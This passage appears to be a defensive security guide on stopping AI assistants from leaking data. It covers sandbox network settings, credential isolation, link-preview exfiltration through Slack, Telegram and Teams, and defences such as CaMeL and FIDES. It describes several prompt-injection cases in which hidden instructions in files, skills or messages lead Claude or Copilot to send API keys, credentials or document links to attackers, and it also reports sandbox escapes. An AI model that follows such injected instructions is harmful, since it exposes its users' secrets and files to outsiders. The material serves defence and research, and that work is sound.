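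PromptArmor ran that demonstration on Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, the more resistant Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records through the same route. Anthropic had advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor and Willison both considered this advice unfair to non-programmers. Anthropic later made a similar point in its May 2026 article, saying that office workers shouldn't have to judge technical commands and that a fixed boundary suits them better.

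Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a second proxy, this one inside the virtual machine. It intercepts traffic to Anthropic's API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests from those of other customers. Anthropic describes this fix only for Cowork, so customers who use the code tool in the chat app should ask whether it has an equivalent.

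Anthropic had thought of the allow-list as a list of places Claude could talk to. It now calls each entry a "capability grant", because permitting a domain permits everything that anyone can do there. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to other common entries:

- npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, lets anyone with a free account publish there.
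- GitHub lets anyone create a public repository, so it can receive data as well as supply code.
- An entry that covers all of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud addresses also covers any server an attacker rents from them.

When deciding which services code can reach, it is most useful to check whether a service accepts uploads under a key that someone else could supply. If it does, the proxy should check the account as well as the domain, as Cowork's now does. A narrower allowlist entry also helps, such as the exact address of one storage area instead of the cloud provider's whole domain.

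An approved server may pass data on even if no one has an account there. In October, Smalley (2026) reported a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used product for running code, in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*. An approved server could be made to contact one that wasn't approved. Vercel had no patch at the time.

### Anthropic's network settings

Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, as it stood in May 2026, gives owners of Team and Enterprise accounts four choices for the code tool:

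| Setting | What the code can reach |
|---|---|
| Network access off | Nothing on the internet; Claude uses packages already installed |
| Package managers only | Approved sources of packages, including npm, PyPI and GitHub |
| Package managers and specific domains | Those sources and any domains the owner adds |
| All domains | The whole internet, except domains Anthropic blocks for legal reasons |

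Network access is on by default for personal accounts, so that Claude can install packages, and off by default for new Enterprise organisations. For Team accounts, the help page gives the default as off in one passage and as access to package managers only in another, so owners should check the setting itself.

Anthropic recommends starting with the network off and adding access as the organisation gains confidence. It says turning the network off eliminates the risk of code sending data out, but the setting doesn't affect MCP connections. An assistant whose sandbox has no network access can still send data through a connector, so an administrator has to review connectors separately.

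### When the strictest setting did nothing

A correct security setting may give no protection if the software applies it incorrectly. Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, the open-source component that Claude Code uses to isolate commands, had this flaw. According to *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity agency, the runtime failed to enforce its network restrictions when the list of allowed domains was empty.

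An empty list permitted everything when it should have blocked everything, so the flaw affected the customers who had chosen the tightest restriction. Anthropic fixed the runtime in version 0.0.16, released on 26 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*.

The official severity score of 1.8 out of 10 understates the problem for a team that was relying on the sandbox to contain a misled model, because the network control was missing. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, told SecurityWeek that such a team couldn't have known its sandbox was effectively off between 20 October and 26 November. Anthropic had attached the CVE number to the runtime rather than to Claude Code, and many Claude Code users had never heard of the runtime.

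Guan found a second flaw in the same network filter. The filter and the operating system could interpret the same domain name differently, so the filter approved a permitted site while the computer connected to a different one. Anthropic said it had found this problem itself and released the fix on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan's report. Neither fix came with a clear public warning to Claude Code's users.

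These cases support Anthropic's conclusion that, in its own products, established components such as the software that runs virtual machines had held up, while the parts Anthropic built around them had failed. A reviewer with limited time should therefore focus on the vendor's own proxy and settings.

Some weaknesses are documented defaults. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, for example because a required program is missing, Claude Code displays a warning and runs commands without it. A company that depends on the sandbox should turn on `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, which stops the commands instead. Claude may also ask to rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox. The user has to approve this, but an administrator can remove the option by setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

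As with Rovo's web search switch, administrators should test the restriction. They should try both a connection and a name lookup from inside the sandbox, using the exact configuration the company plans to deploy. A test with one approved domain would have missed CVE-2025-66479, because the filter failed only when the list of approved domains was empty.

### Limiting the damage when a sandbox fails

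Designers should expect some sandboxes to fail. In July 2026, Pillar Security published a series of escapes from coding agents' sandboxes. The common cause, according to *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026), was that the agent stayed inside but wrote a file that a trusted program outside later ran. Software outside the sandbox should therefore treat files from inside as untrusted. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that researchers escaped Claude Cowork's isolation the same month and reached files on a Mac, and that Anthropic had only partly mitigated the problem.

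The most effective precaution is to keep valuable credentials out of the sandbox, so that code running there can't steal them. An internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026 showed how easily an agent can give credentials up. A researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary setup instructions, but it also asked Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts.

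The user had entered those instructions, so the model had little reason to distrust them. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of reach. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read most of the computer by default, so an administrator has to block access to the folders that contain keys.

When code needs to act on another service, a proxy can hold the real credential and add it only to requests it has checked. Claude Code's web version does this for Git, which programmers use to store and share versions of their code. The sandbox has a limited credential. A proxy outside the sandbox verifies that credential and checks the action, for instance that Claude is changing only the branch, or line of development, assigned to the task, before attaching the real GitHub token (InfoQ, 2025). A misled model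 can still damage that branch, but it can't take the token and use it elsewhere.

Cloud services often give a running program its credentials through a role, which is a set of permissions. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit for AgentCore could read every S3 storage area in the customer's account and every password and key in its secrets store. An attacker who got code into the sandbox would have had the same access. The code tool should have a separate role, limited to the files for the current task. Developers can easily overlook this because AWS allows several parts of AgentCore to share one role.

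If code has to call a paid service, it should use a test account with a spending limit and no real customer data. Someone who steals the account's key can run up only a small bill. OpenAI's advice to use short-lived credentials applies here too. Cowork gives each session its own limited token, which can be revoked without affecting the user's other access.

Short sessions also limit how long harmful files last. The code tool in the Claude chat app deletes its file system after each session, including any harmful program left there. Anthropic warns that injections can still persist in saved memory and connected folders.

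Keeping private data and untrusted content in separate sessions works only if the sessions don't share files. If a finance team has an assistant analyse salaries and later clean up a supplier's spreadsheet, the team should use a separate sandbox for each task, with no shared folder or memory. Cowork can also connect a folder as read-only, or let Claude change files but not delete them, which limits sabotage as well as theft.

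Stronger isolation makes an attack harder to monitor. Companies use endpoint detection software to look for suspicious programs on employees' computers, but that software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Getting packages without opening the internet

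The main drawback of a closed sandbox is that code often depends on packages, ready-made components that programmers publish in public registries. An assistant asked to draw an unusual kind of chart may need a package that isn't installed. If it can't download the package, it has to write the missing part itself or give up.

The simplest alternative is to install common packages in advance. AgentCore's interpreter comes with more than 270 third-party components, and Claude's code tool uses its own pre-installed set when the network is off. This is enough for most work with spreadsheets and documents, though someone has to keep the packages up to date. A malicious package could still attack from inside the sandbox, so pre-installing packages doesn't replace egress control.

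Software development needs a wider choice of packages. A company can run an internal mirror, a server that holds copies of approved packages, and let the sandbox contact only that server. ChatGPT has a similar arrangement. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) describes experiments showing that OpenAI blocked ordinary internet requests from code but let the standard Python and JavaScript installers fetch packages through its own curated proxies. A separate tool could download files from selected public addresses, so a reviewer would have to list it as another way data could leave.

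A package mirror should let the sandbox download packages but not publish them, and it should refuse requests for unapproved packages instead of forwarding them to a public registry. Developers will sometimes have to wait for someone to review a new package. That delay is usually acceptable for an assistant that handles private data, because an attacker can upload to a public registry such as npm as easily as download code from it.

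## Posting to chat and email without leaking data

Connectors that post to chat or send email can leak data even when their permissions look narrow. Suppose an administrator lets an assistant post in one private channel whose members all work for the company. The permission looks harmless because the members are all allowed to read whatever the assistant is likely to post, so the administrator may decide that posting needs no approval. Kemple's guidance for Slack developers, which treats posting as low-risk, supports that decision.

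However, if the message contains a link, the chat service normally requests the linked page to build a preview, and the site's owner receives the full address, including any data in it. The victim in the Slack AI incident had to click a link, but a preview is fetched without a click, so an assistant that can post only in one private channel can still send data to a stranger.

### How link unfurling sends data out

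Link unfurling is the automatic fetching of a posted link so that the chat service can show a preview. According to Slack's *Unfurling links in messages*, Slack's servers must fetch every URL in a message to find out what kind of content it leads to. When an attacker exploits this, the requests follow a fixed order:

1. The assistant reads text that contains the attacker's instructions and retrieves some private data.
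2. The model writes a message with a link to the attacker's site and puts the data in the address. The assistant's software sends the message to the chat service.
3. The chat service confirms that the assistant may post in that channel, and accepts the message.
4. The chat service's own servers request the address. The attacker's site receives the address and can record it in a log.
5. The site returns a page, and the chat service builds a preview from it.

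The data has left by the fourth step. Slack lets people remove a preview from a message, but by the time they see one, the request has already happened.

The company's network filter can't stop this request because the assistant contacts only the chat service, which the company has approved, and the chat service contacts the attacker. In August 2024, Rehberger posted a test link and his server logged a request from Slack's link-expanding program (Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*). In later tests, a link to an image caused requests from three Slack programs.

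A missing link preview in a chat window doesn't prove that no request was made. Slack says it unfurls all links by default, but its examples include a link to an ordinary text page that shows no preview unless the developer asks for one. Slack has to fetch a page before it can classify it. Users can also hide previews in their preferences. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* presents this as a choice about what one person sees, so an administrator shouldn't rely on it to stop the fetching.

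### Anthropic's Slack MCP server

When Anthropic introduced MCP, it published reference servers, including one for Slack. Rehberger found that the Slack server left link previews on for the messages it posted. Embrace The Red's June 2025 *Security Advisory* describes two demonstrations.

In the first, a developer asked Claude Code to analyse a source file containing invisible instructions. Claude took an API key from the project's settings file and posted it to Slack inside a link. In the second, a user of Anthropic's desktop app asked Claude to summarise a document and post the summary for their team. Instructions in the document led Claude to copy the latest message from another channel into a link and post the link in a private channel. Slack then requested the link, sending the copied message to Rehberger's server.

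An administrator can restrict this MCP server to a single private channel. Rehberger warned that people might then feel safe letting the assistant post without approval. Most AI products asked for approval before each tool call, but he expected many users to turn off these approval prompts over time.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server on 29 May. He didn't know whether his report was the reason. Anthropic didn't plan to fix security problems in the archived servers, so there was no official patch, and it told him it didn't object to him publishing. The package was downloaded more than 14,000 times a week, so Rehberger estimated that there could be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. The estimate is rough because an automated build system can download the same package many times.

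The repair takes two settings in the code that posts messages and replies:

- `unfurl_links: false` turns off previews of pages that are mainly text.
- `unfurl_media: false` turns off previews of images, video and audio.

Developers need to turn off both settings, because each affects only one kind of content. Slack says it doesn't crawl the link when both are off. Rehberger published this advice in August 2024, three months before Anthropic released MCP. Willison (2024) repeated it in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* and added that the chat service Discord also fetches links. Slack now advises developers in its documentation to consider turning previews off for messages written by a language model.

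A company should search for remaining copies of the archived server, including in automated build systems, and replace or repair them. Rehberger recommends using MCP servers from the company that makes the product, since that company is more likely to keep fixing them. Slack has announced its own MCP server. A team that switches should still check how the new server handles previews.

### Why the severity scores differ

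The security firm VulnCheck scored the flaw, CVE-2025-34072, at 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while Rehberger scored it 7.5. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the public database where VulnCheck's score appears, had not assessed the flaw itself (NIST's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025)).

Both scores use CVSS, a standard method for turning ratings of a flaw into a number. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling* rates the flaw as easy to exploit over a network, without a login or any action by the victim. It gives high ratings to the loss of confidential data from both the server and other systems, and to the harm an attacker could do by altering those other systems or putting them out of service.

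Rehberger didn't publish the ratings behind his 7.5, so this explanation of the gap is partly a guess. Under CVSS version 3.1, an equally easy attack that exposes data from one system and does nothing else scores 7.5, so he probably left out the harm to other systems. The CVSS version also affects the gap, because VulnCheck used version 4.0, under which the same ratings produce 8.7.

The lower score fits the demonstrations better because a preview request reveals data but doesn't change or disable anything. An attacker could use a stolen key to do both, but that would be a second attack. Neither score measures how exposed a particular installation is. Rehberger says the severity can be high if the assistant has private data and reads untrusted content, and an assistant without private data has little to leak.

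### OpenClaw and Telegram's default previews

Some people talk to an AI agent mainly through a chat app. Every answer is then a chat message, so an attacker can exploit link previews even if the agent has no separate tool for posting.

In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported this problem in OpenClaw, an agent that people can control through messaging apps such as Telegram. With the default Telegram configuration, an injected instruction could make OpenClaw reply with a link containing private data, and the app's request for a link preview would immediately send that data to the attacker. Without previews, the attacker would have had to wait for the user to click the link.

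Setting `linkPreview: false` in the Telegram section of OpenClaw's configuration file closes this route. When PromptArmor turned previews off, its test site stopped receiving data. Later OpenClaw documentation still lists previews as on by default, so each user has to turn them off. The setting covers only Telegram, so anyone who connects OpenClaw to another chat service has to check that service separately.

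PromptArmor wanted chat services to give developers control over link previews, and wanted agent developers to use that control or pass it on to their users. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* summarised this as largely the chat services' responsibility. But for OpenClaw on Telegram, the control already existed, and OpenClaw's developers had left it on the unsafe setting.

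### Copilot Cowork's messages to its own user

Copilot Cowork could message its own user by email or in Teams, Microsoft's chat service, without approval. Microsoft's documentation had said it would ask before sending either kind of message, and the user had no setting to require approval. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, describes how an attacker could use these messages to steal whole documents.

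In the demonstration, the victim uploaded a skill (a file of reusable instructions) in which five of the 81 lines came from the attacker. The victim then asked for a review of the week's work. Copilot found recent files and obtained a "pre-authenticated" download link for each, which let anyone with the link download the file without logging in.

Copilot put the download links into the addresses of external images and sent the user a Teams message containing those images. When the user opened the message, Teams requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker. An address can hold only a limited amount of text, but one short link was enough to give access to an entire document.

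The attack worked in all five trials, however the user worded the request. Five trials are too few for a precise success rate, but enough to show that the model's own resistance was not a dependable defence. PromptArmor first let Copilot choose between two Claude models, then repeated the attack with the more advanced one, Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents.

The user could expand a record of Copilot's actions, but the record did not show the content of the malicious message, including the image addresses. An approval prompt would have helped only if it had shown those addresses. Scheduled tasks increase the risk because Copilot can run the same poisoned skill every week while the user is away.

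PromptArmor described this as a risk in the product's design and did not report a fix. It recommended that administrators block file downloads on sensitive SharePoint sites, which prevents Copilot from obtaining the download links. This also restricts employees considerably, since they can then view those files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

PromptArmor's separate guide, *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), also advises companies to forbid employees from choosing "Don't ask again" for emails and Teams posts. This is good advice for messages to other people, but it would not have stopped the demonstrated attack, which never triggered an approval prompt.

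### Rules for messages that an assistant writes

The software that carries out tool calls should enforce the following rules, because a misled model may ignore them.

The software should first turn off previews and remote images. For Slack, this means setting both unfurl options to false on every message, without letting the model choose their values. These options cover only messages the app posts, so Slack's defaults still apply if a user copies the assistant's draft and posts it by hand. An email sender can't control which images the recipient's mail program loads, so the software should send plain text or remove every remote image. Rehberger also suggests allowing previews for a short list of domains. Each listed domain needs the same scrutiny as one the assistant can open itself.

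The assistant's configuration, not the model, should determine who can receive messages. According to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, an app needs an extra permission, `chat:write.public`, to post in all public channels, and it can post in a private channel only as a member. An administrator can withhold that permission and add the app only to the channels it needs. But an app can also start a direct conversation with a member of the workspace, so the assistant's software still needs its own list of permitted recipients.

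OpenClaw sends ordinary Telegram replies back to Telegram, and the model doesn't choose the channel. OpenClaw also has an action for sending messages that takes the recipient as a parameter. Operators who don't need this action can turn it off with `channels.telegram.actions.sendMessage`.

The software should remove links from messages or, if readers need them, show the full address instead of a label such as "log in again". An app can ask Slack not to make addresses clickable by setting `parse` to `none`. Slack's own text formatting still works under that setting, so the software should remove formatted links itself.

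Messages should also be clearly labelled as written by an assistant, which doesn't prevent a leak but gives readers a reason to be careful. In Slack, the extra permission `chat:write.customize` lets an app post messages that appear to come from a user, with the user's name and photograph. An assistant rarely needs this permission, and an app can't delete these messages with Slack's normal method. In email, the software can add a line saying that an assistant wrote the message.

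Finally, the assistant should ask for confirmation when a message would reach more people than the user has approved. This can happen even within the same channel, since Slack's `reply_broadcast` option shows a thread reply to everyone in the channel. Slack also warns that any app or user in the workspace can access a message's metadata, the structured data an app may attach to it. In the safest design, the model writes only the text and the software sets every other field. The software should also check who belongs to the channel before it posts, because someone may have added a supplier or customer since the user approved the channel.

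Some of this protection can come only from the chat or email service:

| Rule | What the assistant's developer can do | What only the service can provide |
|---|---|---|
| No previews | Turn them off for each message | A working option to turn them off, or channels where they are always off |
| No remote images | Remove images before sending | Blocking outside images when someone opens the message |
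| Fixed recipients | Refuse any recipient not on a list | Permissions that reject posts to other channels |
| Links removed or shown in full | Remove or rewrite them | A display that doesn't make plain addresses clickable |
| Clear label | Use the app's own name and add a line of text | A mark that an app can't remove or imitate |
| Confirmation for a wider audience | Ask before posting | An accurate list of who can read the message |

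PromptArmor has proposed that chat services let customers set aside channels that are safe for language models. If a service offers no way to turn off link previews, the developer should remove all links from the assistant's messages.

### Wrong recipients and phishing links

Even with previews and images turned off, the text of a message can reveal private data to its recipients. If the support assistant copies a billing record into a reply to a customer, there is no suspicious web request for a filter to block. PromptArmor notes that Teams posts also stay in the channel's history. Deleting a message limits who sees it later, but doesn't help once an outsider has read it.

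Willison argues that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest part of the lethal trifecta to remove. This is true of previews, which few people would miss, but much less so of an assistant whose job is to answer customers. Such an assistant should have access only to the records it needs for the current reply.

Phishing requires no private data. An attacker's text can lead an assistant to post a link to a fake login page, as in the second Slack AI demonstration. An assistant that reads strangers' messages and posts to colleagues, but can't access private data, passes Willison's test. It also passes Meta's Rule of Two, unless the designer counts the company's chat as a sensitive system. With Copilot Cowork, the link would come from a co-worker's account, so colleagues would have even less reason to doubt it.

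Previews would do little to help readers spot such a link, because Slack builds them from information in the linked page and the attacker controls what they show. Removing links altogether is more effective, and the same rule should cover buttons and forms. PromptArmor warns that Copilot Cowork can display interactive cards, which an attacker could use to phish the user or submit data to an outside site. Copilot Cowork can also create and edit calendar invitations, so these need the same limits on recipients and links as email.

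Other assistants may also read what an assistant posts. *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that phishing worked on an OpenClaw agent. If an assistant reads a stranger's text and then posts in an internal channel, other assistants that read the channel should treat the post as untrusted, even though it came from inside the company.

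## Keeping untrusted text from directing the tools

The controls on web requests, code and messages take effect when data is about to leave, and by then the model may already be following injected instructions. Developers can also act earlier. Some train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted content, or screen that content before the model reads it. Others assume that the model will sometimes follow those instructions anyway, and build the assistant so that untrusted text can't determine which tools run or where data goes.

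### Training, marking and detection

Chen and colleagues' SecAlign trains a model to follow the user's request instead of injected instructions, and OpenAI trains the agent in its Atlas browser in a similar way. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a second model that OpenAI trained to attack the agent. This model writes an injection, tries it in a simulator, reads a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the injection. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked.

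The automated attacker found methods that OpenAI's human testers and outside researchers had not reported. In one test, a user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led it to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI gave all Atlas users a retrained agent but doesn't expect anyone to solve prompt injection completely. The company published no success rates from before and after the retraining, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining helped.

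*Know Thy Enemy* (2026) reports that a small Llama model trained with its method resisted an average of 94.9 percent of attacks across ten types, compared with 18.8 percent for an undefended version. Those attacks were in the user's own prompt, so the results don't measure resistance to attacks in emails or web pages.

Marking untrusted text requires no training. "Spotlighting" surrounds the text with markers or encodes it, and "sandwich" prompting repeats the user's request after it. *MINE* (2026) uses both as baselines, along with a reminder not to follow instructions in the data. All three depend on the model treating the marked text as data, and the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured is a reason to doubt that it will.

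Detectors look for injections and block or remove them. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes DataFilter, which uses a separate model to delete suspicious instructions and keep the rest of the text. MELON, another of the defences tested in *MINE*, runs the assistant a second time with the user's request hidden. If the assistant behaves the same way without the request, something in the content is probably directing it.

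OpenAI argues that recognising a plausible but malicious business email is the same problem as recognising a lie, and that a detector often lacks the context it needs to do so.

Even a very accurate detector gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If it catches 99 percent of injections and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 100 messages has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent, because the attacker may learn from each failure, as OpenAI's automated attacker does, or the vendor may notice and block the sender. Training and detectors are still worth having because they reduce the number of attacks that reach the other controls, but they don't justify giving the assistant more access.

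### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe while it depends on current language models. They propose giving up some generality. Once an agent has read untrusted input, its design should make it impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six ways to do this:

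| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results, because the model doesn't see them |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | Change what goes into a planned call, such as the text of an email |
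| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads the untrusted text | Falsify what the second model writes |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which ordinary software runs | Falsify values that the program uses |
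| Context minimisation | Software removes text that the model no longer needs, such as the user's original prompt | Influence the steps before the removal |

The action selector is the simplest and suits assistants with narrow jobs, such as a shop's chatbot that looks up orders or sends customers to the right settings page.

Plan-then-execute allows more. If a user asks the assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, the plan has one call to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Instructions hidden in a calendar invitation can't add another call or change the recipient, but they can alter the text of the email.

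A fixed plan protects little if the planned tools are too powerful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that commits to using only search and move commands. An injection could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The plan therefore has to fix the destination as well as the tool.

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed keeping untrusted text away from the model that can use tools. This privileged model receives the user's request and plans the work. When the task involves untrusted text, it passes the job to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The quarantined model's output goes into a variable. The privileged model sees only the variable's name, and ordinary software inserts the contents when it carries out the tool call.

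This protects the plan but not all the data it handles. Suppose the user asks the assistant to answer an email with the information its sender wants. The quarantined model reads that email together with private messages from the mailbox. If the sender is an attacker, hidden instructions in the email can make the model add extra private information to the reply, which the assistant then sends to the attacker as planned. To prevent this, the software has to track what data the reply contains and who may receive it.

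### CaMeL

CaMeL adds this tracking. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the Google DeepMind paper that introduced it, describes a similar weakness in the Dual LLM pattern. In the paper's example, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in some meeting notes and send him a document. An attacker who can alter the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address.

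Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the system using a simpler request, in which the user wants to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model reads only the request. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends the reminder.
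2. A custom interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email. It attaches tags recording where the email came from and who may read it.
3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has to return something in the form of an email address.
4. The address inherits the email's tags, because the program derived one from the other.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool. If the address is one that the user's policies trust, the reminder goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user.

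An injection in the email can change the address in step 3, but the interpreter still checks that address in step 5. CaMeL's tags are called "capabilities", though they are not capabilities in Hardy's sense.

The program can include conditions, such as sending the reminder only if the email mentions a meeting. Untrusted text may then affect which prepared branch runs, but it can't add a new one.

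The division can also protect the user's privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that supplies the planning model would then see the request but none of the user's emails.

### FIDES

Microsoft researchers designed FIDES to do similar tracking in an assistant that plans as it goes (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). FIDES gives each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is "trusted" or "untrusted", and the confidentiality label is the set of people allowed to read the data.

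When the assistant derives something from several sources, the software labels the result untrusted if any source was untrusted, and allows only people who could read every source to read it. If Alice and Bob can read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

FIDES applies two rules before a tool call:

- The trusted-action rule allows a call with serious consequences only if nothing untrusted influenced it.
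- The permitted-flow rule allows the assistant to send data only if everyone who would receive it is already allowed to read it.

Under these rules, reading one email from a stranger could block most useful actions for the rest of the session. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, much like the Dual LLM pattern. The planning model can pass a variable to another tool without reading it, ask a quarantined model about it, or read the contents itself. If it reads the contents, the session becomes untrusted and the assistant loses access to some tools.

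The quarantined model can also answer in a restricted form. Suppose the user wants a calendar event created if any recent email contains a meeting request. The planning model needs only a yes or no to decide, and a policy can accept an untrusted one because it is too short to contain instructions. A second query then extracts the date and time. An attacker could cause an unwanted calendar event but couldn't turn the task into sending mail.

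CaMeL and FIDES differ mainly in when they plan. CaMeL writes the whole program first, and its planning model never sees a tool's result. FIDES can revise its plan after each step, but this risks restricting which actions it is allowed to take next.

### Following the labels through a chat search

The Slack AI attack can be worked through with these rules. Imagine a workspace with three members. Asha has saved an API key in a private channel that only she can use. Ben is a colleague. Cole's account belongs to the attacker, who has planted a message in a public channel. Asha asks the assistant for her key, and the search finds both messages:

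| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Asha's private note | Trusted, because only Asha can write there | Asha |
| Cole's planted message | Untrusted | Asha, Ben, Cole |
| Anything the model writes from both | Untrusted | Asha |

The last row follows from the two above it. The answer is untrusted because one of its sources is, and its permitted readers are the people on both sources' lists: {Asha} ∩ {Asha, Ben, Cole} = {Asha}.

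Suppose the planted message misleads the quarantined model into writing a link with the key in its address. The software can show Asha the answer as plain text, since only she will see it and she is a permitted reader. A working link would send the address, including the key, to the owner of the outside site, who is not a permitted reader, so the permitted-flow rule blocks it. The software doesn't need to detect the injection or identify the string as a key.

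This works only if the designer treats displaying a link as a way of sending data. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests treating links to any site not on an approved list as public channels. By default, FIDES checks tool calls but not answers to the user, which Costa and colleagues treat as harmless, although they note that it could check answers too. Slack AI leaked the key in an answer, so FIDES's default setup would have missed the leak.

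In PromptArmor's phishing variation, the link contained no secret. If a workspace labels everything in public channels as readable by anyone, the permitted-flow rule would allow a link based only on Cole's message, but the trusted-action rule would refuse it because an untrusted message produced it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser policy under which a tool that sends data has to satisfy only one of the two rules. That policy would allow the phishing link, so an assistant that displays links should have to satisfy both.

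The stricter policy can disable harmless links. If Asha asks for the address of a harmless project page that Ben posted, the model's answer is untrusted, so its link won't work. The software could avoid this by copying the link directly from Ben's message and allowing it only if it leads to an approved site. Costa and colleagues also mention research on working out which messages influenced an answer and generating it again from those alone, which could give the answer less restrictive labels.

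### Results on AgentDojo

Most researchers compare these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. In Costa and colleagues' main tests, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on. Hiding untrusted text in variables was not enough alone, because the planning model could still read their contents.

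The zero depends on two decisions by Costa and colleagues. They marked as untrusted every field that any of the benchmark's attacks used, so the test assumes that the labels are correct. They also inspected the results by hand and rejected three attacks that AgentDojo's own scoring had counted as successes against the full system. Across all the systems, they excluded attacks that the policy had blocked, Slack messages that the policy allowed and that contained no web addresses, and attacks that only changed the wording of a text.

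The checks also made the agents less useful. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each completed when there was no attack:

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

A simple average of the four columns falls from 84 percent for the undefended agent to 50 percent for FIDES. An ordinary agent with the checks added averages 42 percent. With o1, an early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent with the weaker model. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

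CaMeL's task completion rate varies widely between tests. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives it as 67 percent. When *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of the published code, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30 percent. The competing system presented in that paper completed 59, and its researchers had an interest in a favourable comparison. The choice of model and the code connecting CaMeL to the benchmark could also explain some of the gap between CaMeL's two completion rates. The evidence for CaMeL's security on this benchmark is much more consistent than the evidence for its usefulness.

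### Tasks that depend on what the assistant reads

An assistant can't plan some requests without reading untrusted text. If the user says "do everything on the to-do list in this email", the email determines which tools the assistant needs. Costa and colleagues found that more than 40 percent of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks were of this kind, compared with 5 percent of its office tasks. Many of FIDES's failures were by design. For example, it did not schedule a payment after reading the payment instructions in an untrusted file.

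Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, reply that the usual comparison is unfair. Researchers count a task as failed if the protected agent needs a person's approval, but commercial agents without such protection already ask for approval before many actions. Labels let the software ask only when it can't show that an action complies with the policy.

They therefore count how many approvals an agent needs for the tasks it completes. Adding basic labels to an agent cut this number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the tasks completed. Their new agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when it plans. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES, and its completion rate without approvals was up to 9 percent higher.

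Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. For an email with ten tasks, the user vouches for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user misses a hidden instruction in the email, that one approval makes the software treat the instruction as trusted from then on. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals on tasks without attacks and assumed that the user would agree each time, so their results don't show whether people would notice a hidden instruction. Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts in Claude Code suggests that many wouldn't.

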